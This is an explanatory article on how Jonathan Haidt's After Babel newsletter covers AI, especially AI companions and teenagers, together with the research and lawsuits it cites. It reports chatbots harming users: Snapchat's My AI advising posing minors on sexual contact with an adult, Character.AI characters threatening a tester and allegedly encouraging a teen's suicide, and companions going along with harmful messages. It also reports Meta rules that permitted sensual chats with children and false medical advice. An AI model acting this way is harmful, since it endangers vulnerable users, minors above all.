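# AI in After Babel, the newsletter of Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch

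## The newsletter, its campaign and its 2023 warning about AI

After Babel is a free weekly newsletter about the effects of digital technology on childhood and on public life. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University's Stern School of Business, started it on the publishing platform Substack in early 2023. Zach Rausch, Haidt's chief researcher, edits it. By March 2026 After Babel had over 161,000 subscribers, and Reletter's directory entry, *After Babel*, listed 201 issues that November.

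The newsletter's title refers to the tower in Genesis whose builders lose their common language. In *About the After Babel Substack*, Haidt applies the story to the early 2010s, when he says sites for keeping in touch with friends turned into platforms where people perform for an audience. He had planned a single book on that change, but the opening chapter, on young people, needed its own book, so he split the project into *The Anxious Generation*, about children, and *Life After Babel*, about liberal democracy. He then started the newsletter to help him write both. The newsletter first covered AI in connection with *Life After Babel*, and only later in connection with *The Anxious Generation*.

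Guests write much of After Babel. Of the twelve posts it published between 9 April and 11 August 2026, seven had only outside authors, including the psychologist Jean Twenge and Sophie Winkleman, an actress who campaigns against screens for children. Haidt keeps every post free because, he says, paying readers can pull a writer toward whatever inflames them. Paid subscriptions fund his staff. The newsletter campaigns as well as covering research, publishing long reviews of studies alongside advice to parents and calls for new laws.

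### The Anxious Generation

Every later post on AI relies on the argument of *The Anxious Generation* (2024). As Columbia Journalism Review summarizes it, depression and anxiety among young Americans rose by more than half within a decade after 2010, and Haidt found similar patterns in Canada, Britain and Australia. He blames two changes. Adults had been taking away children's unsupervised play since the 1990s, and between 2010 and 2015 teenagers switched from flip phones to smartphones with social media. Haidt calls the result the phone-based childhood, in which screens replace play and time with friends in person. He thinks it does the most damage during puberty. The book proposes four norms for families and schools to adopt together: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools all day, and more independence and free play in the real world. According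 to WNYC Studios' *Social Media Goes to Court*, the book has been a bestseller for nearly 100 weeks. Some academics say Haidt has not proved the harm he describes.

### Haidt and Schmidt's four threats

On 5 May 2023, ten months before the book came out, Haidt published *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*, which presented an essay he had written for The Atlantic with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The post was the newsletter's first for the democracy book. Schmidt had read Haidt's earlier work and asked to meet. In a passage cut from the draft, Schmidt admitted that he had been wrong to think it was good simply to connect everybody, and that he had failed to see that hostility between groups would be one of the strongest drivers of engagement, the time and attention that platforms compete for. One reader commented on the post that Schmidt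 had made a lot of money from the system he now deplored.

Haidt and Schmidt (2023), in *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*, named four threats. The first was synthetic media, meaning text, pictures, sound or video that AI has made or altered. Citing a remark about flooding the zone by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, they argued that propaganda can work by wearing people out, without persuading anyone. They were therefore not reassured when the public quickly dismissed fake photographs of Trump's arrest. In their view, each fake, even a harmless one of the pope in a puffer jacket, gives people another reason to doubt true pictures and to believe whatever they like. They expected video with a matching voice to be worse, because an illusion can still affect people who know that it is one.

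They next warned of manipulation by what they called AI super-influencers. They imagined a casino that could build each customer a slot machine tuned to that person's weaknesses, and staff the floor with charming hosts modelled on the customer's friends and favourite actors. In their view, personalised feeds were already the slot machine, and chatbots would be the hosts. Companies could use the chatbots to sell, and criminals and foreign agents could use them too.

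The third concern was adolescents. TikTok had overtaken its rivals partly because its algorithm was better at tailoring the feed to each user, and Haidt and Schmidt expected AI to improve this tailoring on every platform and eventually to generate much of the content. They also pointed to My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat had designed to behave as a friend. A journalist and a researcher, posing as underage teenagers, had got it to give advice on masking the smell of alcohol and planning a first sexual encounter with a 31-year-old man. Haidt and Schmidt expected that even after companies fixed such failures, commercial pressure would favour artificial friends that flatter users and ask for nothing back.

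The fourth threat was that AI would strengthen authoritarian governments, which already used it to track citizens and could now manipulate opinion more cheaply at home and abroad. They gave the example of TikTok in Russia, where the feed shifted toward pro-Russian material almost as soon as the invasion of Ukraine began.

The evidence for all this was uneven. The claims about trust and addiction rested on research into social media from before generative AI, and the claims about AI rested on analogy and a handful of products that were a few months old. The third threat also depends partly on how much of teenage distress social media explains, which is disputed. If it explains only a small part, a more powerful feed would multiply a small effect. An artificial friend, however, could harm or help a child whatever the truth about Instagram. Haidt and Schmidt expected the worsening within 18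 months, in time for the 2024 presidential election.

### Five reforms, and Iyer's objections

Both men disliked heavy regulation, but they saw a market failure that companies would not correct by themselves, and they worked through possible remedies with a group of engineers at MIT. They chose five, meant mostly to restore trust. Platforms would have to verify the person behind each account, as banks do, though users could still post under a pseudonym. AI-generated material would carry a watermark. Platforms would open their data to outside researchers, and would lose some of their legal protection when they promoted harmful content. The fifth reform was a higher age of "internet adulthood". The first draft of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 covered everyone under 16, but lobbying brought the age down to 13. The final law made companies liable only if they actually knew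 that a user was younger, so a ten-year-old can get an account by entering a false birth date.

In June 2023 After Babel published a reply by Ravi Iyer, a psychologist and data scientist who had advised Haidt on the essay and had spent more than four years at Meta trying to make its products less harmful. In an accompanying note, Haidt admitted that he should have used more of Iyer's advice the first time. In *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, Iyer accepted all four threats but doubted the remedies, because his years at Meta had taught him that removing bad posts one by one achieves little while the product's design rewards people for writing them. He reported that bullying and misinformation fell measurably when Meta removed some of the incentives that made political posts spread.

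| Haidt and Schmidt's reform | Iyer's change |
|---|---|
| Authenticate all users, including bots | Make reputation matter, without identifying people |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Certify genuine material at its source |
| Require data transparency | Ask above all for the results of companies' own product experiments |
| Make platforms liable for some of what they promote | Write design rules that work like building codes |
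| Raise the age of internet adulthood to 16 and enforce it | None |

Iyer argued that Uber drivers behave well because good ratings are worth money, and that the company knowing their names has little effect. Plenty of people behave badly online under their own names. He would require new accounts to earn the community's trust before their posts could spread widely, and let them lose it through downvotes, as on Reddit. This would also address the concern of a reader of the May post who feared that authentication would expose whistleblowers. He considered watermarks weak because people who mean to deceive will use open AI models and leave the watermark off. He preferred provenance records, which log a picture when someone takes it and each time someone edits it, so that a missing record is the warning sign.

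Iyer's third change, which has the most scientific weight, would let outsiders see the experiments in which companies constantly show an altered product to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. These experiments can separate cause from correlation, which surveys of teenagers mostly cannot. Their results would then inform the building codes. Iyer would hold platforms to the same standard as builders, who are not responsible for every fire but are responsible for using flammable materials.

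Readers found weaknesses in the reputation scheme. One noted that anybody can open a new Reddit account, which Iyer's waiting period partly addresses, and that an organised group can downvote a person it dislikes, which the waiting period doesn't prevent. Only the experiments and the building codes among Iyer's changes carry over to chatbots, the newsletter's later subject, because a child alone with a chatbot has no other users to vote and no doubtful photograph to check. Iyer returned to rules for both technologies in a May 2025 post, *Eight Policy Principles to Guide our Relationship with Digital Technology*.

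### What has come true

Synthetic media has spread much as Haidt and Schmidt expected. A news summary of the second International AI Safety Report, which the blogger Kip Currier reposted in early 2026, lists better and more numerous deepfakes among its main points. Their warning that sexual deepfakes could become an epidemic has proved sound for teenagers. In a survey of young Americans that the child-safety organisation Thorn published in March 2025, about one in eight knew someone who had been targeted with fake nude images. Two months later, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish such images of real people without consent and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law is close to the ban Haidt and Schmidt had asked for. It is much harder to establish whether the fakes have also lowered trust in general, since Haidt and Schmidt thought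 trust was already falling.

The personal chatbots of the second threat have arrived, but researchers disagree about their effect on opinion. In a 2026 commentary, *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel describe a growing number of researchers who think that chatbots nudge users toward expert consensus and moderate views, roughly the reverse of the 2023 forecast. Brady and Finkel disagree, arguing that a free product funded by advertising has to capture attention. That argument applies less to a chatbot that users pay for.

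The Pew Research Center found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots and that three in ten say they do so daily, according to OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025). These figures don't show whether chatbots harm teenagers, and the largest legal findings so far concern social media. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices aimed at children, and days later a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had addicted a young girl, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In conversation with Jonathan Haidt, author of The Anxious Generation* (2026). The verdicts support Haidt's premise about social media but offer little evidence of what AI has added to it. The fourth threat is the hardest to assess because Haidt and Schmidt named no outcome that would count for or against it.

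The age limit has spread further than the other reforms. Australia began to enforce a minimum age of 16 for social media in December 2025, and France and Malaysia have also passed limits. The results are contested. The Australian government counted 4.7 million accounts banned or deactivated, but John Q (2026), in *The social media ban that wasn’t*, wrote from Australia that most children were still active and that the minority who had lost their accounts felt left out. He formed this impression within weeks of the start, partly from people he knew. In July 2026 Iyer, Haidt and Rausch declared the policy a success. The newsletter also seems to have become less favourable to parental consent. In 2023 Iyer welcomed a higher minimum age partly because parents could still let a child of 13 to 15 open an account, but in November 2026 After Babel ran an essay titled *Why Parental Consent Policies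 for Social Media Do Not Help Families*.

### From amplifier to subject and back

AI was a side topic at first. Two of the twelve entries in After Babel's archive from 29 March to 27 July 2023 were about it, the May post and Iyer's reply, and both treated AI as something that would make social media worse. Haidt still described it that way in 2025. Mattingly reports in *Expert Warns of Next Online Danger Coming for Kids* that he told USA Today AI would take social media's "pathways of harm" and "multiply them".

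In August 2025 After Babel began to treat AI as a separate subject. Haidt and Rausch introduced *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We’re Giving It Our Hearts*, an essay by the AI developer Mandy McLean, as the first of several on social chatbots. Four more followed within three weeks, on 14, 20, 22 and 26 August. The concern was now that AI companions, chatbots that serve as friends or romantic partners, could do harm directly and not only through a social media feed. That November Haidt and Rausch collected all five essays in *Don’t Give Your Child Any AI Companions*.

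A week later the newsletter ran Haidt's *The Devil's Plan to Ruin the Next Generation*, which The Free Press had published first. The essay discusses a viral prompt that asks ChatGPT how it would destroy the next generation, without their noticing, if it were the devil. ChatGPT produced a seven-step plan, from eroding attention to turning everything into a marketplace, and Haidt commented on each step. Despite its use of ChatGPT, the essay mostly falls outside the series, because it seldom criticizes AI. It mentions "AI slop" in the third step, discusses Meta's companions in the fourth, and refers to bots in a few other places, but its conclusion blames smartphones, tablets and social media. Haidt was stunned that the plan matched what he thought technology was already doing to children. The match is weak evidence, since a language model learns from published writing, and by 2025 that included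 a decade of argument about phones and young people, much of it his. The essay's support comes from national surveys of high school seniors, in which the share who say that life often feels meaningless began to climb around 2013, long before chatbots. The essay drew more than six times as many likes as the post on companions.

AI does not appear in any of the twelve titles from 9 April to 11 August 2026. Nor does it appear in the titles of two September posts on After Babel's *The Case Against The Phone-Based Childhood* page, on phone-free schools and on the evidence against social media, or in the four later titles in Reletter's listing, which runs to mid-November. But some posts without AI in their titles still discuss it. Haidt's TED talk, which the newsletter posted on 2 June, covers AI companions and toys. Six days later the newsletter reprinted a chapter by the historian David Courtwright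 on "limbic capitalism", his term for industries that profit by driving people to overconsume whatever rewards the brain. The chapter begins with computerised slot machines, which Haidt and Schmidt had also used as an image in 2023. In their introduction to the chapter, Haidt and Rausch wrote that they "know for certain" that AI will supercharge such industries, because the companies building it must earn back enormous investments.

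## Essays on teenagers' attachment to chatbots

Three of the newsletter's August 2025 essays describe how AI companions affect their users. Mandy McLean wrote the first and most detailed one. She taught high school, later led research at an education company, and founded a firm that uses AI to analyse classroom discussions. She says she is not against AI.

### Emotional offloading

McLean's main idea is emotional offloading, which means turning to a chatbot for comfort, advice or closeness that would otherwise come from people. The term is modelled on cognitive offloading, which means handing mental tasks to a tool. Bill Gates and others had predicted that AI would take over drudgery and leave people more time for one another. McLean replies that people have begun to hand their relationships over to AI too. She worries most about teenagers, who learn empathy and how to settle quarrels by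 practising with people who push back. They don't get that practice from a companion that answers instantly and always approves.

McLean puts much of the blame on how companion apps make money. Most are free at first, but users then run into delays, message limits and lapses in the chatbot's memory, which a subscription removes. The more attached users are, the more these interruptions annoy them. Long conversations also give the company more data. Character.AI, the app she examined most closely, offers chatbots based on celebrities and fictional characters and lets users create their own. Its privacy policy allowed it to disclose personal information to advertising and analytics providers, and it is not bound by the confidentiality rules that apply to therapists.

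Soon after its launch, Character.AI reported that the average visit lasted about 29 minutes and that users who sent a first message went on to spend more than two hours on the platform. Those figures show that the app holds attention, as a good video game also does. The pricing is better evidence for McLean's argument because it gives the company a reason to want users to become attached.

### McLean's two accounts

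McLean tried Character.AI, first with a birth date that made her 18. The app's first recommendation was "Noah", a moody rival with nearly 600,000 interactions. Although she typed little more than "OK" and "What happens next?", Noah made advances, then became threatening when she tried to leave. The next recommendation, a pair of bullies with over 1.5 million interactions, moved quickly to simulated sexual coercion. Two other characters insulted her. When she opened a second account as a 13-year-old, the bullies were no longer available, but she could still have the same chats with Noah and the two characters who had insulted her.

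One person's test of four chats showed that in the summer of 2025 a 13-year-old could reach a character that ignored a refusal, although the App Store by then rated the app 17+. The test was too small to show how common such behaviour was. Robb and Mann (2025) also criticise companion platforms for relying on the age users give, in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report for the nonprofit Common Sense Media.

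### The Setzer case

McLean also tells the story of Sewell Setzer III, a boy from Orlando, as his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged it in an October 2024 lawsuit. Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. The App Store rated the app 12+ at the time, and his mother thought it was a game. He grew attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, which told him it loved him, and he paid for a $9.99 subscription with a card meant for school snacks. He became withdrawn, quit basketball and fell asleep in class. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood problem and suggested less screen time, but nobody around him knew about the attachment. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last conversation in which, Garcia alleges, the chatbot encouraged him.

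Garcia sued Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the app's founders and licensed its technology. Her case rested partly on strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a dangerous product without proof that it was careless. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle her case and several others. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

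Because the case was settled, no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. Garcia says her son's mental health declined sharply after he began using the app. JURIST describes him as already struggling when the chatbot allegedly encouraged him. Both accounts can be true, since a troubled boy may seek out a chatbot that then makes things worse, but only a trial could have tested whether that happened.

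Character.AI has since ended open-ended chat, the feature at the centre of the case, for users under 18. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would do this by 25 November 2025, and would limit minors to two hours of chat a day, then less, until that date. They may still create stories and videos with the characters. Lawyers for the families worried about how suddenly losing the chatbots would affect teenagers who had come to depend on them.

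In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, after a year of what it called legal, regulatory and operational headwinds. A coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children in any sale, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). The court then ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. The buyer will receive adult users' accounts and chat histories but no accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The inclusion of adults' chat histories supports McLean's earlier warning that a conversation with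 a companion is a business asset. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

### Conversations posted on Reddit

Kristina Lerman, a professor of informatics at Indiana University, and Minh Duc Chu, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, studied more than 30,000 conversations, compared with McLean's few. Their essay, *Artificial Intimacy*, presents the results. The full study is *Illusions of Intimacy*, by Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025).

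The researchers found nearly 40,000 screenshots of chats in posts from 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about companion apps. They transcribed the screenshots with an AI model that reads images, which was about 90% accurate. They kept exchanges in which both sides spoke; these were usually about five turns long. They used software to score every turn for eight emotions, and for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm.

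To test for mirroring, they compared how emotions changed over time in each chatbot's replies with how they changed in its own user's messages, and then in those of randomly chosen users. The chatbots followed their own users more closely. When any of the eight emotions surged in a user's message, the chatbot's replies contained more of it than usual. Psychologists regard such mirroring as one way infants bond with caregivers and partners grow close. The chatbots mirrored their users imperfectly, expressing less anger and disgust and more joy and optimism.

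The chatbots kept mirroring users when conversations turned harmful. More than a quarter of the exchanges contained severe harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm, and users usually introduced it. The chatbots went along with roughly 60 to 70% of the sexual and violent messages and about 45% of the harassment, and refused or deflected fewer than one in ten. They went along with messages about self-harm less often, but about 27% of their replies to those were incoherent or blank. These shares are rough because an AI model classified the replies and agreed with human judges only 61% of the time.

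People chose which conversations to post, and they tend to post the funny or shocking ones. Chu and colleagues say that their sample contains too many extreme exchanges, so the figure of a quarter is not a rate for ordinary use. The rise in harmful content that they report could also reflect a change in what Reddit users chose to share. This selection affects the mirroring result less, because that result compares the two sides of the same exchange. But the researchers did not run the same test on conversations between people, and two strangers discussing a funeral would also both score as sad. They also did not ask users whether they felt closer to a chatbot that matched their mood.

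The study also provides little evidence about children. The researchers had no ages for individual users, so they estimated each forum's characteristics from the other forums its members visited. They estimated coping style by placing each forum on a scale between a forum for people who drink heavily and one for Alcoholics Anonymous. Companion forums scored as younger, more male and more prone to avoiding difficult feelings than forums about human relationships. Lerman and Chu admit that research on children and adolescents has barely begun, and their warnings about adolescents rest mostly on a comparison with social media. McLean cites the same study in her essay, so the two pieces are not independent evidence for the same conclusion.

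### Turkle and pretend empathy

Sherry Turkle also uses the phrase "artificial intimacy", which appears in Lerman and Chu's title. She uses it to describe what these chatbots offer, a feeling of closeness to a machine that simulates understanding and care. Turkle, a professor at MIT, has studied people's relationships with computers since the late 1970s. Her essay is a new preface to *Reclaiming Conversation*, her 2015 book on how phones were displacing conversation.

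Turkle begins *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI* with a college reunion in June 2024, where she told a talking version of ChatGPT that she was finding the occasion hard. It answered with concern so convincing that it took her aback, even after several days of practice with it. She then explained to her classmates why a chatbot cannot know or hear anyone, but in the following days they asked her to help them install it.

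Turkle thinks that people develop empathy and a capacity for intimacy by working through friction with others, who differ from them and may disagree or be hurt. People also avoid this friction when they can. In her fieldwork, people in the 2010s preferred texting because talking face to face was stressful. Talking to a chatbot avoids even more friction, because no other person is involved. A chatbot has no body or life of its own and risks nothing in the conversation, so Turkle calls what it offers pretend empathy. She fears that people who get used to this will be satisfied with less from one another.

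In the autumn of 2023, a few months after Eric Schmidt and Haidt had warned about artificial friends for teenagers, Schmidt told Turkle that a chatbot therapist would be superior because it would have read every paper on anxiety. She thinks this mistakes conversation for a transfer of information.

Turkle's claim that a chatbot cannot empathise is close to true by definition, since she defines empathy as caring about someone and committing to stay. The claim that people who talk to chatbots become worse at talking to each other does not follow from that definition. It concerns effects over years, and the preface supports it with observation and anecdote. Research that Lerman and Chu cite gives it some indirect support. People have rated chatbots' replies as more compassionate than those of doctors and crisis counsellors, but can find a reply less empathetic once they know a machine wrote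 it, so they apparently still want somebody to be there. Turkle has since developed the argument in a book, *Artificial Intimacy: Who We Become When We Talk To Machines*, which HBG Academic's *Sherry Turkle* dates to 29 September 2026.

### How many teenagers use companions

To show the scale of the problem, McLean and many news reports cite the finding that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used an AI companion and 52% use one regularly. The figures come from a nationally representative Common Sense Media survey that Robb and Mann wrote up in July 2025. The survey defined companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025). It excluded homework helpers but could include ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them for personal conversation, according to BusinessGhana's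 *Hopefully not Grok’s companions*. McLean defines companions more narrowly, as apps built to simulate a relationship, and sets them apart from ChatGPT. The 72% therefore doesn't show how many teenagers use apps like the one she tested. The Pew Research Center's later figure for teenagers who use chatbots of any kind is lower, at 64%.

Most of the teenagers told Common Sense that talking to an AI was less satisfying than talking to a person. Nearly a third found it at least as satisfying, including 10% who found it more satisfying.

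One advantage of the broad definition is that it covers emotional offloading to general chatbots as well as companion apps. According to JURIST, OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week. One family has sued OpenAI over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, but the company denies that its product caused his death. General chatbots also reach younger children. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% use AI of some kind and nearly a quarter use it daily. More than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety.

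### Does heavy use make people lonely?

The best-designed study in McLean's essay is a four-week randomized trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. She reports that heavier users were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot, and spent less time with other people. Her summary is accurate, but the word "randomized" can make this finding sound stronger than it is.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum.

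| Comparison | Who decided | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Researchers, at random | Lower (−0.04) | Lower (−0.07) |
| Expressive voice instead of text | Researchers, at random | Lower (−0.03) | Lower (−0.11) |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Researchers, at random | Higher (0.03) | Lower (−0.06) |
| More time per day | Participants | Higher (0.03) | Higher (0.10) |

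The numbers are regression coefficients, with loneliness measured on a scale of 1 to 4 and dependence on a scale of 1 to 5. The link between heavy use and loneliness is in the bottom row, which reflects how much participants chose to use the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which addresses the simplest objection, that lonely people talk to chatbots more. But someone whose relationship broke up in the second week could still have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

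The randomised results fit the essays less well. The expressive voice made people less dependent than text did, but it should have made them more dependent if people grow more attached to more humanlike machines. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers also adjusted for time spent, and the voices themselves led people to talk longer. The benefits of voice also faded among heavy users.

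Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain either change, because the study had no group without a chatbot. The participants were also very different from Setzer. Their average age was 40, they talked to the chatbot for about five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion app.

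### Displacement and benefits

McLean also relies on a survey of 1,006 adults, mostly college students, who used the companion app Replika. Only 8% said Replika displaced their in-person relationships, compared with 13% of those in crisis. McLean treats the higher figure as a warning. She does not say how many people were in crisis, and if the group was small, a few answers could account for the difference. The figures also depend on users' own judgement. Someone who is slowly withdrawing from friends may not notice, or may blame the app for a withdrawal that began earlier.

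The most striking evidence of benefit comes from the same survey. According to Chu and colleagues, 3% of the Replika users, which would be about 30 people, credited the chatbot with relieving suicidal thoughts. McLean says that a chatbot can feel like a lifeline but leaves out this figure. The figure has the same weakness as the 8%, since nobody knows what would have happened to those people without Replika. Other studies cited by Fang and colleagues found that chatbots reduce loneliness, at least in the short term.

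In defining emotional offloading, McLean assumes that the comfort would otherwise come from people. A paediatrician who commented on her essay agreed with much of it but questioned that assumption. The paediatrician refers a child for counselling almost every working day, knowing that the child will wait weeks or months to see anyone, and will be seen only if the family can pay. For a child on that waiting list, the fair comparison may be between a chatbot and no help at all. None of the three essays cites a study that makes this comparison.

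## The case for keeping AI companions and toys from children

On 24 November 2025, with the holidays approaching, Haidt and Rausch told parents in capital letters not to give their children any AI companions or toys. They recommended ordinary toys, sports equipment and shared experiences instead. The second half of their post on After Babel consists of extracts from the five August essays, but the first half makes an argument of its own:

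1. Smartphones and social media entered childhood before anyone knew what they would do to children, and many young people paid for the mistake.
2. Some of the same companies now offer AI companions, and they still make their money from engagement.
3. Companions will replace the human relationships that children need, and will not add to them.
4. Scientists often take decades to agree that a technology is harmful.
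5. Parents and lawmakers should therefore assume that any technology that radically alters childhood is harmful until somebody shows that it is safe.

Haidt and Rausch draw much of their urgency from what happened with social media, but other researchers dispute their account of it.

### Social media as a precedent

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote in a 2024 Nature review of *The Anxious Generation* that science did not support the book's suggestion that digital technology was rewiring children's brains and causing an epidemic of mental illness. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2026) stands by that review and cites a National Academies of Sciences committee that found "small effects and weak associations" between social media and health. She considers violence, economic hardship and trouble at school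 much better predictors of young people's mental health problems. She also notes that the number of American children who lost a parent to guns or a drug overdose more than doubled between 2011 and 2021. Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, also found only a weak link.

In September 2026, Haidt, Rausch and two colleagues replied to people who call the concern about social media a moral panic, in the After Babel post *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe For Teens*. Its opening, which Reletter reproduces, cites academic studies, the testimony of hundreds of bereaved parents and thousands of internal company documents. Haidt and Rausch had already set out their evidence in April 2026, in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*.

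The two sides disagree most directly about whether social media use comes before depression. Odgers has tracked thousands of children aged 10 to 14 since 2008. According to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she finds that depressed girls use social media more, but that using it does not seem to predict later depression. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms, and another in which use rose before depression did.

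Another apparent contradiction is easier to resolve. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* recounts a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents, which found that digital technology explained 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and Rausch prefer a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, in which depression was about twice as common among those who used social media for at least five hours a day as among those who used it for under an hour. Neither finding establishes causation, but both can be correct, because the 0.4% covers all users and many technologies, while the British comparison covers only the heaviest and lightest users of social media.

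After Babel cites an analysis of 32 experiments, which found that cutting back on social media reduced depression and anxiety. Odgers says no study has tested whether removing social media improves teenagers' mental health. Her claim is compatible with the analysis because the experiments mostly enrolled young adults, usually for a week or two. The participants also knew they had cut back, and some may have expected to feel better.

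Much of this dispute matters less for companions than it may seem. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) distinguish the "product safety question", whether social media is reasonably safe for children, from whether it has worsened the mental health of whole populations. A product can badly hurt a few children without changing a national average, and regulators would still want it withdrawn from sale. Odgers says there are harms online, and mainly disputes the claim about populations. If she is right, the newsletter has less reason to predict that companions will cause another epidemic, but parents still have to ask whether a given chatbot is safe.

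The argument has also become personal. In October 2026 a court case revealed notes of a meeting where Meta executives discussed getting academics to disavow Haidt. *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) found no direct reference to Odgers in the notes, and Odgers says Meta does not fund her research. The notes are evidence about Meta's conduct, but they don't show how large the effects are.

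### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta is also the newsletter's main example of a social media company carrying its habits into AI. In August 2025 Reuters obtained its internal chatbot rules, a document of about 200 pages that Meta's legal and policy teams and its chief ethicist had approved. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and listed as acceptable a reply praising the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. They also let the chatbots give false medical information, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). Meta's spokesman said the examples were errors that contradicted company policy and that Meta had removed them.

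In *Meta's AI Companion Policy Is Outrageous*, Mock (2025) attributes the rules to the company's business. Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, had earlier supported the Setzer lawsuit as head of policy at the Center for Humane Technology. Meta puts its chatbots inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, where people already discuss private matters, and Mock argues that such conversations reveal fears and desires that advertisers have never been able to see. Meta's terms of service are loose enough to let it use these conversations to sell advertising. But the terms don't show that Meta has done so, and the leaked rules show what Meta permitted but not why. Mock also carelessly writes that a third of teenagers who use companions prefer them to human relationships. In the Common Sense survey Mock cites, most of that third found talking to an AI only as satisfying as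 talking to a person.

Mock predicted that Meta would change only when the law required it, and called for two laws. One would keep companion and therapy chatbots from minors. The other would classify AI systems, including free ones, as products, so that an injured child's family could sue, just as it could over a faulty car seat.

Even without either law, Meta limited teenagers to chatbots for education and creativity, and a spokeswoman admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). Officials put pressure on the company around the same time. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Hawley ordered Meta to preserve its records for Congress, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, according to Georgetown Law's *AI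 Companions & Harms to Children*. So publicity and the threat of law achieved more than Mock expected. But Meta called the changes "interim", and a company can easily withdraw a voluntary rule, which was Mock's main worry.

### The comparison with aliens

Haidt and Rausch also give a reason for the harm that is unrelated to business, which is that nobody can really explain why chatbots do what they do. Programmers write a spreadsheet's instructions, but a large language model develops as its makers feed it vast quantities of data, and it may answer the same question differently each time. Haidt and Rausch then imagine intelligent, seemingly friendly aliens landing on Earth. Parents would not let their children play with the aliens, or their teenagers fall in love with them, until they were highly confident that the aliens were safe.

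A company can learn a good deal about how its chatbot behaves by running thousands of test conversations and counting how often it goes wrong, even though nobody can fully trace a chatbot's answer to its causes. Doctors similarly learned from trials what many drugs do long before anyone knew how the drugs worked. This gap in understanding also cannot explain the newsletter's leading example, since people at Meta had written down that romantic talk with children was acceptable.

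The comparison with aliens works better as a point about parents' lack of experience. People are hard to explain too, but parents know roughly what to expect from a babysitter, and few had any such experience with companions in 2025. Unlike aliens, though, companions have manufacturers that regulators can inspect and parents can sue. The comparison also supports a broader conclusion than Haidt and Rausch want, because it would apply equally to a chatbot that explains fractions, and they advise parents only about companions and toys.

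### Will companions replace friends?

Haidt and Rausch write that "we can be confident" on this point, but in a footnote to the same post they call the research "very sparse" and say no study has demonstrated lasting effects. Only a study lasting years could show what happens to children's friendships, so their confidence must have another basis, mainly the comparison with social media.

The footnote singles out a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship. The link appeared mainly among people who had few friends offline, used the chatbot heavily or told it a lot about themselves. But the unhappiness may have come first, because unhappy people with few friends have the most reason to look for a companion.

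In *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that companions remove the friction from which adolescents learn to deal with people. McLean and Turkle make much the same argument. Bernstein relies partly on a June 2025 advisory from the American Psychological Association, which warned that relationships with AI "may displace or interfere with" healthy real ones. The evidence supports the association's wording better than the newsletter's, which uses "will" instead of "may". Haidt and Rausch list this advisory among several from "leading health authorities", but the others come from UNICEF, the Children's Commissioner of England and Fairplay, a campaign group.

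### A child with no one else to talk to

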